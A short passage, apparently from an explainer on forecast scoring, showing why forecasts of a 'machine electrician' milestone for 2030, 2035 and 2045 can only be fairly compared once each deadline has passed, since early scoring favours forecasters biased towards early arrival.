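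Changing the adviser's 40% and 30% to 35% for both dates is certain to improve her total score, but at the end of 2030 a fair comparison can include only her answer for 2030. Lowering that answer from 40% to 35% helps her score if the machine electrician hasn't arrived by then and hurts it if it has.

Scoring the 2035 answer early when the machine has already arrived, and the outcome is therefore known, would again favour people who expect everything soon, because later deadlines would be scored only for milestones that arrive early. Medical statisticians have used a score with this flaw, and Taggart and colleagues show that it also ranks the forecaster biased towards early arrival above the better one. A full test of forecasts repaired across 2030, 2035 and 2045 therefore has to wait until the end of 2045, however many of the milestones arrive before then.
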